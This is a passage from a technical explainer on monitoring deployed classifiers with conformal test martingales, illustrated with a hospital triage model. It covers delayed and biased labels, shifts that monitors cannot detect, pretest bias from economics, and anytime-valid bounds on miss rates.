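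Quiet cases before the change help detection here because they add scores from the old population to the reference, whereas a fixed bet loses money during them. If the rise to 15% comes after 1,000 quiet cases, and the bettor has placed no losing bets in the meantime, detecting it takes a little over 300 labels.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* considers an extreme case, in which a harmful shift is already present when monitoring starts and the reference contains no cases from before it. The deployed cases are then exchangeable with one another, so the martingales don't grow. Starting the monitor before the shift improved detection in the paper's simulations, but only a small fraction of the martingales still detected a shift that lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

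### Late, missing and wrong labels

All these delays are measured in labels, and labels may arrive weeks after the prediction. If final diagnoses take 14 days, the gate lets through another 560 prediction sets before the first label from the changed population arrives. If the miss rate has doubled, those sets contain 56 extra misses, compared with the 7 that accumulate while the bettor gathers evidence. For large shifts, the department would gain more from faster final diagnoses than from a better betting strategy.

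Late labels don't cause false alarms, as long as the delay is unrelated to the outcome. For a fixed model and threshold with independent misses, Dubey and Huo prove that a monitor can process labels in the order they arrive, provided it fixes its stake before opening each batch. In simulations with seven patterns of delay, false alarms stayed near 2%, against a limit of 5%. A constant delay postponed the alarm by exactly the length of the delay. Cases that the operator decides in advance not to label don't cause false alarms either. The monitor places no bet on them, so evidence accumulates more slowly.

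The guarantee fails when a label's chance of being late or missing depends on whether the case was a miss. This is likely in a hospital, because a patient whose disease wasn't on the list may go home undiagnosed or turn up months later at another clinic. Suppose the true miss rate has risen to 20%, but clinicians eventually confirm the diagnosis for only 40% of the missed patients and 90% of the covered ones. Of every 100 patients, 8 missed and 72 covered ones enter the record. The recorded miss rate is 8/80, exactly 10%, so the monitor gathers no evidence of the change however many labels come in.

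Proxy labels can have the same effect. A clinician who sees the model's list before settling on a diagnosis may choose one from the list even when the correct diagnosis isn't on it. If that happens in half of the true misses, a real miss rate of 20% again appears in the record as 10%. In both cases, more data make the department more confident in the wrong miss rate.

### The probability of a shift after silence

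How reassuring silence is depends on power, the probability that the test would have raised an alarm by now if a shift had occurred. Let π be the probability of a shift before anyone looks at the monitor. By Bayes' rule,

P(shift | silence) = π(1 − power) / [π(1 − power) + (1 − π)(1 − δ)].

If the prior probability of a shift is π = 0.2 and the false-alarm budget is δ = 0.05, silence from a test with a power of 0.9 lowers the probability of a shift from 20% to about 3%. With a power of 0.3, silence lowers it only to about 16%. The lower power is realistic, since Dubey and Huo measured a power of 0.31 for a two-point excess after 6,000 labels. If the real false-alarm rate is below δ, the probability of a shift given silence is slightly lower than these figures, but at a power of 0.3 it can't fall below about 15%.

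The test's power, its probability of raising an alarm after a shift, can't be computed without assuming the shift's size and start date. The same monitor may have a power of 0.99 against a doubling of the miss rate that began last month and almost none against one that began this morning. The false-alarm budget doesn't determine the power in either case. A department that reports only "no alarm at the 5% level" therefore omits the power, which determines how strongly the test's silence counts as evidence against a shift.

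Long silence doesn't reduce the probability of an undetected shift to zero either, because new shifts can always occur. Suppose shifts occur at random, once every 200 days on average, and each one triggers an alarm after exactly the delay in the first table. If the monitor is silent today, any undetected shift must have occurred within the last delay period. The probability of such a shift is about 1% for rises to 20%, 3% for rises to 15%, and 16% for rises to 12%. These figures are the same after two months of silence as after two years.

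### Changes that leave the p-values uniform

The shifts so far have been detectable in principle, given enough clean data and a suitable bet, but sometimes the bet is unsuitable. The Simple Jumper's bets are all linear in the p-value, so they too miss the symmetric spreading described earlier. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) adds bets that are curved in the p-value. One of them, f(p) = 3p² − 3p + 1.5, is greater than 1 when the p-value is near 0 or 1. It averages 1.19 in the earlier example of a bell curve whose standard deviation doubles.

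No bet can detect a change that leaves the p-values independent and uniform. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) uses a constructed example to examine whether a drastic change can do this. Each case has an input x and an answer y, which follow a two-dimensional normal distribution. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 1/2. Given x, the answer has mean x/2 and variance 3/4. The score is the density of y given x under this distribution. This would be the ideal score for prediction, and it depends only on how far y lies from x/2.

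If the means move from (0, 0) to (20, 10) while the variances and the correlation stay the same, the mean of y given x is 10 + (x − 20)/2, which is still x/2. The distance between y and x/2 has the same distribution as before, so the scores do too, and the p-values remain uniform. The same holds whenever the mean of y moves by half as much as the mean of x.

In the simulation, 10,000 cases came from the old distribution and 10,000 from the new one. On a plot they form two entirely separate clusters, yet the Simple Jumper's wealth kept shrinking. A much smaller shift, to (2, 2), which is not on the line, raised the wealth above 10^255.

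Hallberg Szabadváry calls such changes A-cryptic, where A stands for the score. He observes that failing to detect this one doesn't hurt the forecaster. As long as the p-values are uniform, the sets still miss at rate α, and in his example the prediction intervals don't get wider either. After the move to (2, 2), by contrast, intervals with a 10% miss rate under the old distribution would miss about 31% of the time. He concludes that these tests detect changes that disturb the p-values, and with them the predictive guarantee, but not other changes.

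A follow-up, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), extends this from one example to shifts in general. It splits the divergence between the old and new distributions into a part that comes from changes in the distribution of scores, which a test can detect, and a part that comes only from changes in which cases receive a given score, which it can't. In the Gaussian example, the total divergence is 200 per case, and all of it is in the part the test can't detect. Someone who knew the old distribution and looked at x directly would need only one case to be sure of a change.

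Both papers warn that an attacker could exploit the hidden part by designing a shift that leaves the monitor silent. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining the predictive score with a second one, such as a case's distance from the centre of the old data, which detects his example immediately. Several monitors can also run side by side, but they have to share the false-alarm budget. With five monitors at δ = 0.01 each, the required log-wealth rises from 3.0 to 4.6 and every delay grows by about half. A score designed for a particular shift can remove its hidden part, but the operator has to know in advance what to look for.

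### When the average holds and a group does not

The argument that coverage survives is correct, but only if the prediction sets and the test use the same score and the same reference. If the sets use the fixed threshold q while the test uses a growing reference, the p-values can return to uniform after a shift because the reference has filled up with new cases, even though the sets still miss too often. The argument also applies only to the average miss rate over all patients, so some patients may face a higher rate.

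Suppose 20 of every 100 patients are over eighty, and at first the sets miss 10% of patients in each age group. Then a new referral policy, say, sends in older patients with more complicated illnesses, while the younger ones become easier to diagnose. The sets now miss 6 of the 20 older patients and 4 of the 80 younger ones. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but among patients over eighty it has risen to 30%. If the rest of the score distribution balances out in the same way, the p-values remain exactly uniform, and no test based on them alone will detect the change.

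Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation is enough to make detection very slow. If the overall rate rose only to 12%, the monitor would need about 36 days to detect the change, even though the rate among older patients had risen far more.

In practice, miss rates can differ widely between groups that share a single threshold. Dubey and Huo calibrated a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mixture of questions from eight subjects, then tested it on one subject at a time. The miss rate was about 5% for engineering and 48% for philosophy. Each subject had only 30 questions per trial, so the individual figures are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. A steady average over such a mixture would therefore be a poor guide to the miss rate on philosophy questions.

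The obvious remedy is to monitor groups separately. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) does this for groups defined by the true label. In the triage example, each pneumonia patient's p-value would come from ranking that patient only among other pneumonia patients. These p-values stay uniform if pneumonia becomes more or less common, but not if the distribution of the model's scores for pneumonia patients changes. The paper pairs this test with one for label frequencies, and multiplying the two wealths gives another valid test of exchangeability.

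The department could run one miss monitor per age group, but each would take longer to detect a change. With 8 older patients a day and a budget of δ = 0.01 for their monitor, detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 30% takes about 30 labels, or four days. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 376 labels, or 47 days. Some groups will still be too small to give timely alarms, and for them a silent monitor is very weak evidence that nothing has changed.

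### Monitors that never see a miss

Because labels are slow and expensive to get, many operators instead monitor the inputs or a model output such as confidence. Liu and colleagues, for example, apply their test to the uncertainty of an image classifier. These monitors can react within minutes when a scanner breaks, but neither an alarm nor silence is direct evidence about misses.

The Gaussian example shows both failures. A monitor of x would raise an alarm at once after the harmless move to (20, 10). If instead the means stay at 0 and the correlation changes from 1/2 to −1/2, the distribution of the inputs stays the same, and so does the distribution of everything the model computes from them. The distribution of the answers on their own is also unchanged. But the model still predicts x/2 when the correct centre is −x/2, so its 90% intervals now miss about 28% of the time. No monitor without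 labels can detect this change, no matter how sensitive it is or how long it runs.

Changes in the inputs can also destroy coverage without moving the signal the operator has chosen. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, monitored a classifier of graphs (networks of nodes and links). A second model estimates how much each link contributes to a classification, and their main signal measures how much importance the originally decisive types of link have lost. When those links disappeared gradually, the signal raised the alarm a median of 13 time steps before coverage collapsed, so it can warn earlier than any monitor that waits for misses. When the background of the graphs became denser instead, coverage collapsed in all 30 runs without an alarm. The researchers had predicted this failure, because a denser background doesn't change which links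 the classifier relies on.

Two other detectors, which look for changes in graph structure, did detect the denser background in 100% and 97% of runs after Szandala and Raczkowski set the thresholds so that a harmless change caused no alarms. But choosing such thresholds requires an example of a harmless change, which a new deployment may not have. At the default threshold, one of the two detectors also raised the alarm in 87% of the runs with the harmless change.

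An input monitor is still useful as an early warning, since its alarm can prompt the department to adjudicate more cases immediately. But its silence can't replace the labels that adjudication provides. Even a modest random sample of adjudicated patients gives direct evidence about the miss rate. The input monitor supports a conclusion about misses only if the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same, which it cannot test.

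## Does trusting only after a passed test bias the result?

The gate's rule is familiar to economists and statisticians. An analyst tests an assumption and, if the test doesn't reject it, applies a method that needs the assumption. The analyst then reports the method's usual error rates as if there had been no test. The resulting distortion is called pretest bias, and the clearest measurements of it come from economics.

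### Passing a test for parallel trends

To estimate the effect of a policy, economists often compare the change in a group that got the policy with the change in a group that didn't. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which is known as parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel before it began.

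Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, searched three leading economics journals and found 70 papers from 2014 to mid-2018 that show such a check in a plot. Twelve had the data and standard errors he needed. For each, he assumed the groups were drifting apart at a constant rate and calculated how fast the drift would have to be for the check to detect it half of the time. The check passed if no estimate from before the policy was individually significant at the 5% level.

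With such a drift, a nominal 95% confidence interval for the average effect missed the true value in 9% to 76% of cases, depending on the paper. Among the simulated data sets that passed the check, it missed in 9% to 87% of cases. Keeping only the data sets that passed raised this error rate for nine of the twelve papers and lowered it for two. It also increased the bias in the average effect by up to 48%, and the bias in the effect for the first period after the policy by up to 103%.

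Passing the check can increase the bias because the estimates share noise. Every estimate, before or after the policy, measures the gap between the groups relative to the same reference period. Suppose the true policy effect is zero, but the gap grows by 1.96 per period. There is one estimate from before the reference period and one from after, each with a standard error of 1. The early estimate then averages −1.96, so the check detects the drift about half the time. The late estimate has a bias of +1.96.

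If chance makes the gap in the reference period look too small, both estimates move up. The early one moves towards zero, which helps the data pass, and the late one moves further from the truth. Roth gives the general formula, which for one estimate on each side is

extra bias = (covariance of the two estimates / variance of the early one) × (mean of the early estimate among passing data sets − its true mean).

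With equal noise in every period, the first factor is 1/2. Among the data sets that pass, the early estimate averages about −1.16 instead of −1.96, so the extra bias is 0.40 and the total bias is 2.36. A nominal 5% test of the policy effect wrongly finds an effect in two thirds of the passing data sets, compared with half of all data sets. The sign of the extra bias therefore depends on whether the noise that helps a data set pass the check also makes the final estimate worse.

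When the trends are parallel, any check that treats upward and downward drifts alike leaves the estimate unbiased. In Roth's simulations, the actual error rate among passing data sets was between 1% and 5%, against a nominal 5%.

A check also screens out some bad studies, so its overall effect depends on whether this benefit outweighs the bias it adds. In the two-estimate example, if one study in five has a drift and the check detects it half of the time, the average bias among the studies that pass is about 30% lower than without a check. If the check detects the drift only 10% of the time, it removes too few bad studies to offset the added bias, and the average bias is about 8% higher.

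In *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, Ghose Chowdhury (2026) simulated data with no policy effect and a drift of 0.10 standard deviations per period. A nominal 5% test found an effect in 71.7% of all the data sets and in 24.9% of those that passed the check. Passing the check therefore didn't justify quoting a 5% error rate, since the actual rate was still about five times that. The fall from 71.7% seems at odds with Roth's finding that passing usually raises the error rate. One possible explanation is that the figures pool several sample sizes. Small samples pass the check more easily, and the final test also rejects less often in them.

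### How bad the worst case can be

Roth's simulations use drifts of a particular shape, whereas Kabaila and Farchione (2010), in *The coverage probability of confidence intervals in regression*, calculate how low the coverage can fall across all possible true parameter values. Their example uses a real data set with twelve observations of weight gain and feed intake, three under each of four treatments. The analyst first runs an F test, at the 5% level, of whether weight gain rises with intake at the same rate under every treatment. If the test passes, the analyst assumes equal rates, which makes the interval for the difference between two treatments much shorter. For the least favourable true rates, the nominal 95% interval contains the true difference only 8.46% of the time.

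That figure is a minimum, not a forecast for a typical data set, and it applies at an intake far from the average, where unequal rates matter most. But the setting is not unusual. The full model has eight coefficients for twelve observations, so the test can miss large differences between the rates. Coverage also depends on how strongly the estimate of interest correlates with the estimates the test uses. That correlation is 0.97 in these data, and Kabaila and Farchione find poor coverage whenever it is above about 0.7.

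A test that rejects more readily raises the minimum coverage. Kabaila, Mainzer and Farchione (2018), in *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the coverage probability*, study repeated measurements on the same people. One model for such data gives shorter intervals but assumes that lasting differences between people are unrelated to the explanatory variable. A Hausman test of this assumption determines whether to use that model or a safer one that doesn't need it. With 100 people measured three times each, the minimum coverage of a nominal 95% interval is about 75% when the test's level is 0.05. It is much closer to 95% when the level is 0.50, because the test then selects the safer model far more often.

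The level of the pretest corresponds to the gate's false-alarm budget δ. If the triage department raised δ from 0.05 to 0.50, its alarm would sound at a wealth of 2 instead of 20. A bettor who knew the new miss rate would then need about 16 labels instead of 67 to detect a doubling in misses. But up to half of all departments where nothing has changed could get a false alarm.

Kabaila and colleagues also compared the two-stage procedure with always using the safer model, adjusted to the same minimum coverage. The safer model gave shorter intervals on average whatever the level of the pretest, so there is no reason to use the pretest in that problem.

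### The misspecification paradox

In all these examples, the damage came from a false assumption that the test failed to detect. A different objection is that testing an assumption makes it false even when it was true. Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023) call this the misspecification paradox and review the literature on it in *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*

A normality test with a 5% level rejects one in twenty samples drawn from a normal distribution. The samples that pass exclude these, so their distribution differs from that of all normal samples. Yet a method derived for normal samples is then applied only to the ones that pass. The same argument holds for any test that can raise a false alarm.

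The paradox still holds but has no consequences if the method's result is statistically independent of the test's outcome. For example, an analyst might check normality on standardised residuals and then test the mean. If the data are in fact normal, the two results are independent, because the shape of a normal sample is independent of its mean and spread.

A method once popular for analyzing crossover trials in medicine shows the opposite extreme. In these trials, each patient gets two treatments, one after the other, and the analysis compares them within patients. That comparison is misleading if the first treatment still has an effect during the second period. Many researchers therefore tested for carry-over and, if they found it, used only the data from the first period. According to Shamsudheen and Hennig, Freeman showed in 1989 that this procedure finds false differences between treatments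 too often, even when there is no carry-over. The carry-over test depends strongly on the same data as the comparisons that follow it.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has argued that the paradox is harmless if the check is independent of the main question. In his contribution to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Hennig accepts the argument but replies that independence doesn't hold exactly for the vast majority of such tests, so someone has to investigate each case.

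Some recent general results are encouraging. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) constructs tests whose outcome becomes independent of the original data in large samples if the model is correct, so relying on a correct model only after it passes causes no bias. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, report a related theorem by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille. Under that theorem, if the tested assumption holds exactly, inference after passing any of a broad class of pretests remains valid, though possibly too cautious.

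Both results take for granted that the tested assumption is correct, which is what the analyst wanted to find out. *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity* (2022) compares how small departures from a model affect an estimator's bias and the test's power. It concludes that neither a pass nor a failure is in general evidence about whether the estimator is valid, unless the analyst adds assumptions that no test can check.

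### What silence does to exchangeability

A version of the paradox also arises with the conformal gate. Suppose there are three deployed scores without ties, and a crude test raises the alarm if each score is larger than the one before. On an exchangeable stream, each of the six possible orders has probability 1/6. If the test stays silent, the increasing order is impossible and the other five each have probability 1/5. The orders are no longer equally likely, so conditioning on silence breaks exchangeability, the property the test was meant to check.

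When the reference keeps growing, trusting only after a passed test doesn't bias the next prediction set, because the new score's rank is independent of the order of the earlier scores. The conformal gate is therefore like the normality test on residuals, where the paradox is true but harmless, and the independence is exact for any number of cases.

But the protection covers only some uses of the record. On an exchangeable stream, the p-values are independent of the complete, unordered collection of scores, so the monitor's silence does not affect a threshold computed from the calibration patients and all deployed patients together. Silence does affect a threshold computed from only the most recent patients, because if the monitor bets on small p-values, recent scores are more likely to be small compared with earlier ones when it stays silent. This bias is slight while nothing changes but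 grows after a shift.

### The sign of the bias after a shift

If the department's patients change so that scores rise, coverage when the test stays silent can be better or worse than it would be if the calibration were trusted regardless of the test result. The direction depends on which patients are used to set the threshold.

The miss rate of the fixed threshold q among the new patients depends on which 99 patients happened to be in the original calibration sample. If half of all possible calibrations give a high threshold, which now misses 15% of the time, and half give a low one, which now misses 25% of the time, the average miss rate without a gate is 20%.

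Each department checks its miss monitor once, after 100 new patients, and the monitor raises an alarm if there are 19 or more misses. It stays silent with probability 84% in a department with the high threshold and 6% in one with the low threshold. Among departments where it stays silent, 93% therefore have the high threshold, and the next prediction set misses with probability 15.7%. The gate selects the better calibrations, as it does without a shift, but far more strongly.

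Selection helps the department here, but when the test stays silent, the department still gets more than 15% misses instead of the 10% it expects. Most of the damage in this design comes from the test's low power, and selection offsets part of that damage.

Now suppose the department refits its threshold only when the miss monitor raises no alarm. It starts the monitor at a wealth of 1 and checks it after 99 new patients. If there is no alarm, which here means at most 17 misses by the old threshold, those 99 patients become the new calibration set. The refitted threshold is the 90th smallest of their scores.

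All 99 come from the new population, so a department that refitted in any case would get an average miss rate of exactly 10%. The departments that refit only after a pass do worse:

| Miss rate of the old threshold among new patients | Share of windows that pass | Average miss rate after refitting on a window that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no shift) | 99% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 29% | 12.6% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 17.5% |

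Trusting a calibration only after a passed test biases its threshold downward, because a window passes by having few large scores, and few large scores also produce a low threshold. The more comfortably a window passes, the more patients its refitted threshold tends to miss. Suppose the old threshold misses 20% of the new patients. If a window happens to contain 17 such misses, the refitted threshold misses 11.1% of new patients on average, compared with 15.4% if the window contains only 12.

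Roth's formula explains why the two designs differ. The number of observed misses and the chance of the next miss are positively correlated with the old threshold, but negatively correlated with a refitted one, so refitting on a record that has few misses by luck makes the next miss more likely. As in Roth's simulations, the bias among results that pass is largest where passing is hardest. This bias hardly ever occurs in the last row, but in the middle row more than a quarter of all departments would refit on a biased window and see nothing wrong.

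A growing reference set mixes the two effects. The test is more likely to stay silent when the calibration scores are high and the recent scores are low, and both kinds of score go into the threshold. The direction of the net bias then depends on the size of the shift, when it happens and the bets used in the test.

### Gates that also look at the current case

The gate described so far depends only on earlier cases. Many systems also check the current case and issue a prediction set only if, for example, the model is confident or the input looks familiar. This second selection can change coverage a lot, even without any distribution shift.

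Suppose the triage model is confident about 60% of patients, and its prediction sets miss 4% of them and 19% of the rest. The overall miss rate is then the promised 10%. It falls to 4% if the gate passes only the confident cases, but rises to 19% if the department uses the sets only when the model is unsure, which is when doctors want a second opinion. Such a department needs selection-conditional coverage, meaning coverage among the cases that the gate lets through.

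If the rule is fixed and depends only on the current input, the department can correct the bias by applying the rule to its calibration patients too and keeping only those who pass, though this leaves a smaller calibration set. If 59 of the 99 pass, the threshold is the 54th smallest of their scores. A new patient who passes is exchangeable with those 59, so coverage among such patients is 54/60, again exactly 90% if there are no ties.

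Rules that compare the current case with others, such as one that lets through the ten most promising cases of a batch, need more care. For these rules, Jin and Ren's method JOMI, from *Confidence on the Focal* (2024), swaps each calibration case in turn with the new case and checks whether the rule would still select the case now in the new one's place. The calibration cases that would be selected form the reference set. If the rule depends on the new case's unknown answer, the method repeats this for every candidate answer.

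In a stream, calibrating on all the earlier cases that the gate let through can fail badly. Suppose a system issues a prediction set only if the current input looks stranger than the one before, and stranger inputs always have larger scores. If the gate lets through both case 2 and case 3, then case 3 must look stranger than case 2, so its score is always larger. In an exchangeable pair, that would happen only half of the time.

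The swap gives a different reference set. It excludes case 2, because exchanging cases 2 and 3 would make the third input look less strange than the second. It includes case 1 if that input also looks stranger than case 2's. Given that the inputs of cases 1 and 3 both look stranger than case 2's, the two cases are equally likely to have the larger score, so ranking their scores is a valid basis for coverage.

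Some published methods contain mistakes of this general kind. In *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, Sale and Ramdas (2025) found errors in claims that existing strategies for choosing calibration cases in a stream guarantee selection-conditional coverage, and proposed strategies that preserve exchangeability between the selected case and its calibration cases. An operator who bought or built a selective system before this paper appeared has reason to check which strategy it uses.

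If the sets have a 10% miss rate among patients who pass a fixed rule on the input, they keep that rate among patients who pass it while the shift test is silent, provided that nothing has changed, the test uses a growing reference and the gate uses only the test's past p-values. Under these conditions, the p-values are independent of the next patient and the unordered collection of earlier cases. Whether the next patient passes the rule, and how that patient ranks among all earlier patients who passed it, depend only on that patient and that collection. After a shift, neither the independence nor the 10% miss rate is guaranteed, and silence may again favour lucky thresholds.

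### When checking is worth it

None of this shows that a department should switch off its monitor. Shamsudheen and Hennig think much of the literature is too pessimistic about testing first, because it studies two situations separately. The plain method performs best when its assumption holds, and a more robust method performs best when the assumption fails. A combined procedure, which tests the assumption and then chooses a method, tends to come second in both situations. But an analyst who doesn't know which situation applies may still do best with the combined procedure, because it is never much worse than the best method.

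Their simulation compares two groups of 20 and 30 observations using a t-test, a rank test, or a combined procedure that uses a normality test to choose between them. Suppose the analyst expects roughly normal data half of the time, heavy-tailed data a quarter of the time and skewed data a quarter of the time. The t-test then misses a real difference 16.4% of the time, the rank test 13.0% and the combined procedure 12.5%. The combined procedure's advantage of half a percentage point over the rank test comes partly from extra false positives, since its false-positive rate is 5.2% instead of the nominal 5%.

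Shamsudheen and Hennig prove that the combined procedure beats both of its components for at least some mixture of the two situations if four conditions hold:

- The main method is clearly better than the fallback when the assumption is true.
- The fallback is clearly better when the assumption fails in the way the analyst fears.
- The test is good at telling those two situations apart.
- The test's outcome is approximately independent of the results of both methods, whether or not the assumption holds.

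The conditions carry over to the triage department, with prediction sets as the main method and a fallback such as a senior doctor's own list. If the doctor's list is always available and just as good, the department should use it every day and doesn't need a gate. The third condition is the hardest to meet. A monitor that needs 36 days to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 12% hardly distinguishes the two situations, but it distinguishes them well when the miss rate doubles. Before any shift, the growing reference satisfies the fourth condition exactly. After a shift, the results with the fixed threshold and with the refitted window show how far dependence can move the miss rate.

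The review also criticises how people choose their tests. Most tests check whether the assumption is exactly true, but they should detect only the violations that would mislead the main method. This is another argument for using the miss monitor with prediction sets.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw take that idea further for parallel trends. They ask whether the violation before the policy was acceptably small, rather than whether the groups moved exactly in parallel, and then widen the confidence interval to allow for it. Let S be the size of the violation before the policy and M the largest size the analyst considers acceptable. Their key assumption is that the violation after the policy is no larger than S if S is at most M, but could be any size if S is above M.

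The analyst estimates S and compares the estimate with M. If the estimate is above M, the analyst reports no interval. Otherwise, the analyst reports an interval that allows for a bias of up to κ × S and for the uncertainty in the estimate of S. κ grows with the number of periods after the policy because violations can add up over time. If S is the largest change in the gap between the groups from one period to the next, κ is 2 for an average over three later periods. In large samples, the intervals have their stated coverage among the data sets that pass, as long as the true S is not too close to M.

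They apply this to a reform in Vietnam that abolished elected district councils in some provinces. For two outcomes, cultural programmes and tap water, the violation before the reform was acceptable, and the new intervals were wider than the conventional ones. For a third, agricultural centres, the groups had moved so differently before the reform that the method gives no interval.

This solves the statistical part of the pretest problem, since the interval remains valid after selecting for passed tests. But Mikhaeil and Harshaw acknowledge that no data can confirm their assumption, which links what researchers can see to what they can't. The triage department would have to assume that if the excess miss rate has been small so far, it won't be larger among the next patients. That may be reasonable for a slow seasonal drift in the patient mix, but the past rate is weak evidence of what will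 happen when the hospital replaces its scanner.

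## What can be claimed without assuming that nothing has changed?

In the parallel-trends example, the corrected intervals rested on an assumption about later periods that no data could confirm. Prediction sets need such an assumption too. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that if the data may shift in any way at any time, no method can guarantee a low miss rate for every set it issues, unless some of those sets include every possible outcome. Weaker claims can still be made, mostly about averages over past patients.

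### Why the next set has no guarantee

The true miss rate of a prediction set is the probability that it fails to contain the true outcome, given everything known when the set is issued. Fang asks whether a method can, with high probability, keep this rate at or below α for every set in an endless stream. Such a guarantee would also cover a set that the operator picks after looking at the data so far, such as the first one after a bad week. Methods with this guarantee exist for cases drawn independently from a single distribution.

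Under arbitrary shifts they can't exist, and the proof is short. Suppose the answers are numbers and the method always returns a bounded interval.

1. Pick a number K so large that, if nothing changes, the interval for case t lies between −K and K with probability at least 99%.
2. Let the data shift at case t. The earlier cases and the current input keep their old distribution, but the answer now comes from a bell curve centred so far beyond K that it falls between −K and K at most 1% of the time.
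3. The method computes its interval from the earlier cases and the current input alone. The interval therefore still lies between −K and K with probability at least 99%, and whenever it does, its true miss rate is at least 99%.

The same reasoning applies to a list of diagnoses, although it has no K. If the triage model's list omits any diagnosis, the next patient could come from a population in which people with these symptoms have that diagnosis, so only a list of every possible diagnosis is guaranteed to include the correct one.

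The shift test can't help, because the shift begins with the current case, case t. The p-values, bets and wealth before case t have the same distribution whether or not the shift happens, so the gate is open equally often either way. A larger calibration set or a more powerful test doesn't change this.

It is reasonable to believe that diagnoses in a real hospital don't all change overnight, but this is still an assumption, and Fang's proof shows that some assumption of this kind has to come from outside the data. He mentions that it would be enough to know how much more or less likely the shift has made each kind of case. Operators rarely know this, and errors in estimating it undermine the guarantee.

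### What silence implies by arithmetic

One very bad prediction set barely changes an average over a thousand sets, so claims about averages can hold under any shift. The simplest of these claims requires no probability theory.

Take the miss monitor whose bets suit a miss rate of 20%. It doubles its wealth after a miss and multiplies it by 0.889 after a covered case. If M of the first t labelled patients were misses, the wealth is 2^M × 0.889^(t − M). The gate is open only if this number is below 20. Taking logarithms gives

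0.693 × M − 0.118 × (t − M) < 3.00, and therefore M < 3.7 + 0.145 × t.

If the monitor has stayed silent, there have thus been at most 18 misses among the first 100 labelled patients and at most 148 among the first 1,000. This holds even if the patient population has changed ten times, as long as the labels are correct.

As t grows, the cap approaches 14.5% of all cases, which is the miss rate at which this bettor breaks even. The cap depends on the bet. For a bettor who prepares for a miss rate of 15%, it is also 18 misses in 100 cases, but only 130 in 1,000.

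The cap is much weaker for recent patients. If 90 of the first 900 patients were misses, the monitor that doubles its wealth on a miss can stay silent even if the sets miss 58 of the next 100. Its wealth falls so far over the first 900 that these later misses may not raise it to the alarm threshold.

### From observed misses to a true average

The cap applies to observed misses. By luck, a department can have 10 misses among 100 patients even though its prediction sets had a true miss rate of 15%. To allow for luck, it can use a confidence sequence, an interval that it recalculates after every case and that has a limited probability of ever being wrong.

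The reason such an interval exists under any shift is that each true miss rate is, by definition, the expected value of the corresponding miss, counted as 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The running total of true miss rates minus observed misses therefore has an expected change of zero at every step, however the rates move. It is a fair game like the bettor's, and inequalities of the same family as Ville's limit how far it can stray. Fang compares three such limits from earlier work. In one of them, the total of the true miss rates over the first t cases exceeds the number of observed misses by at most

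margin = √(2v × ln(1 + √(v/ρ) / (2δ))), where v = t/4 + ρ,

for all t at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The operator has to fix the constant ρ in advance, and Fang uses 20. With δ = 0.05, the department's bounds on the average true miss rate so far are:

| Labelled patients | Margin | Bound if all that is known is silence | Bound if 10% were misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.8 | 33.8% | 25.8% |
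| 1,000 | 44.3 | 19.2% | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 154.4 | 16.1% | 11.5% |

The third column adds the margin to the largest number of misses at which the test stays silent, and the last column adds it to the actual number. Both columns use the same labels, so a department that reports only "no alarm" discards information and would do better to publish the number of misses and the bound.

The 95% refers to all streams, including those whose gate has shut. It means that the probability of the gate ever being open while the bound is wrong is at most 5%. Among only the streams whose gate is open, the share with a wrong bound can be higher. If a shift leaves only one gate in ten open, that share could be up to half. The bound also covers only labelled patients, and it extends to the others only if clinicians choose at random whom to adjudicate.

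With those limits, the running average is a useful measure of past performance. It is the chance that the set for a patient picked at random from those already treated would miss. An auditor can rely on the bound on any date, even one chosen because of how the data looked. But the running average implies almost nothing about the next patient. If 1,000 sets had a true miss rate of 10% and the next one is certain to miss, the average rises only to 10.09%.

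### Running and rolling averages

A rolling average, which covers only the most recent cases, comes closer to what a clinician wants to know. Fang simulated 10,000 predictions from a regression model, with a target miss rate of 5% and shifts after cases 4,000 and 7,000. In the median run of ordinary split conformal prediction, the running average miss rate peaked at 7.9%, while the average over the latest 500 cases peaked at 27.9%.

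Rolling averages are much harder to bound, because the total over a recent window is the total up to now minus the total up to the start of the window, and both totals are uncertain. Suppose the department has 1,000 labelled patients and a steady 10% miss rate. For the latest 500 patients, the margins of error on the two totals add up to 82 misses, so the bound is 26.5%. For the latest 100, they add up to 94 misses, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

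Longer monitoring makes this worse, because both margins grow with the length of the whole record while the window stays the same. Fang proves that the problem persists for any window that grows no faster than the square root of the number of cases, including windows of fixed length. It does fade for a window that always covers, say, the latest half of the record.

A department could also start new confidence sequences on dates it sets in advance and divide the 5% among the sequences. With twelve monthly sequences of 1,200 labels each, the bound for a month with 10% misses would be 15.2%, which is still usable. The bound doesn't get worse over the years if the department accepts a separate 5% for each year.

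Fang controls the averages as well as measuring them. His method builds on adaptive conformal inference, which enlarges the sets after a miss and shrinks them after a covered case. It keeps the observed misses plus the margin below the target at all times. When another miss would break that limit, it abstains by returning a set that excludes nothing.

Abstaining is unavoidable for this kind of guarantee. Since a shift can make any informative set miss, a method may issue one only if the average miss rate would stay within the target even if that set missed. With a target of 10%, the first nine patients must get the full list of diagnoses, except with a probability of at most δ. In the simulations with two shifts, Fang's method for the running average abstained in 16% of the first 4,000 cases and 3% of the later ones. The median run's worst running average was 3.9%, below the 5% target. With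 a fixed window of 500 cases, the guarantee for the window still held, but the method abstained 96% of the time, so the sets were of little use.

### If the shift is small

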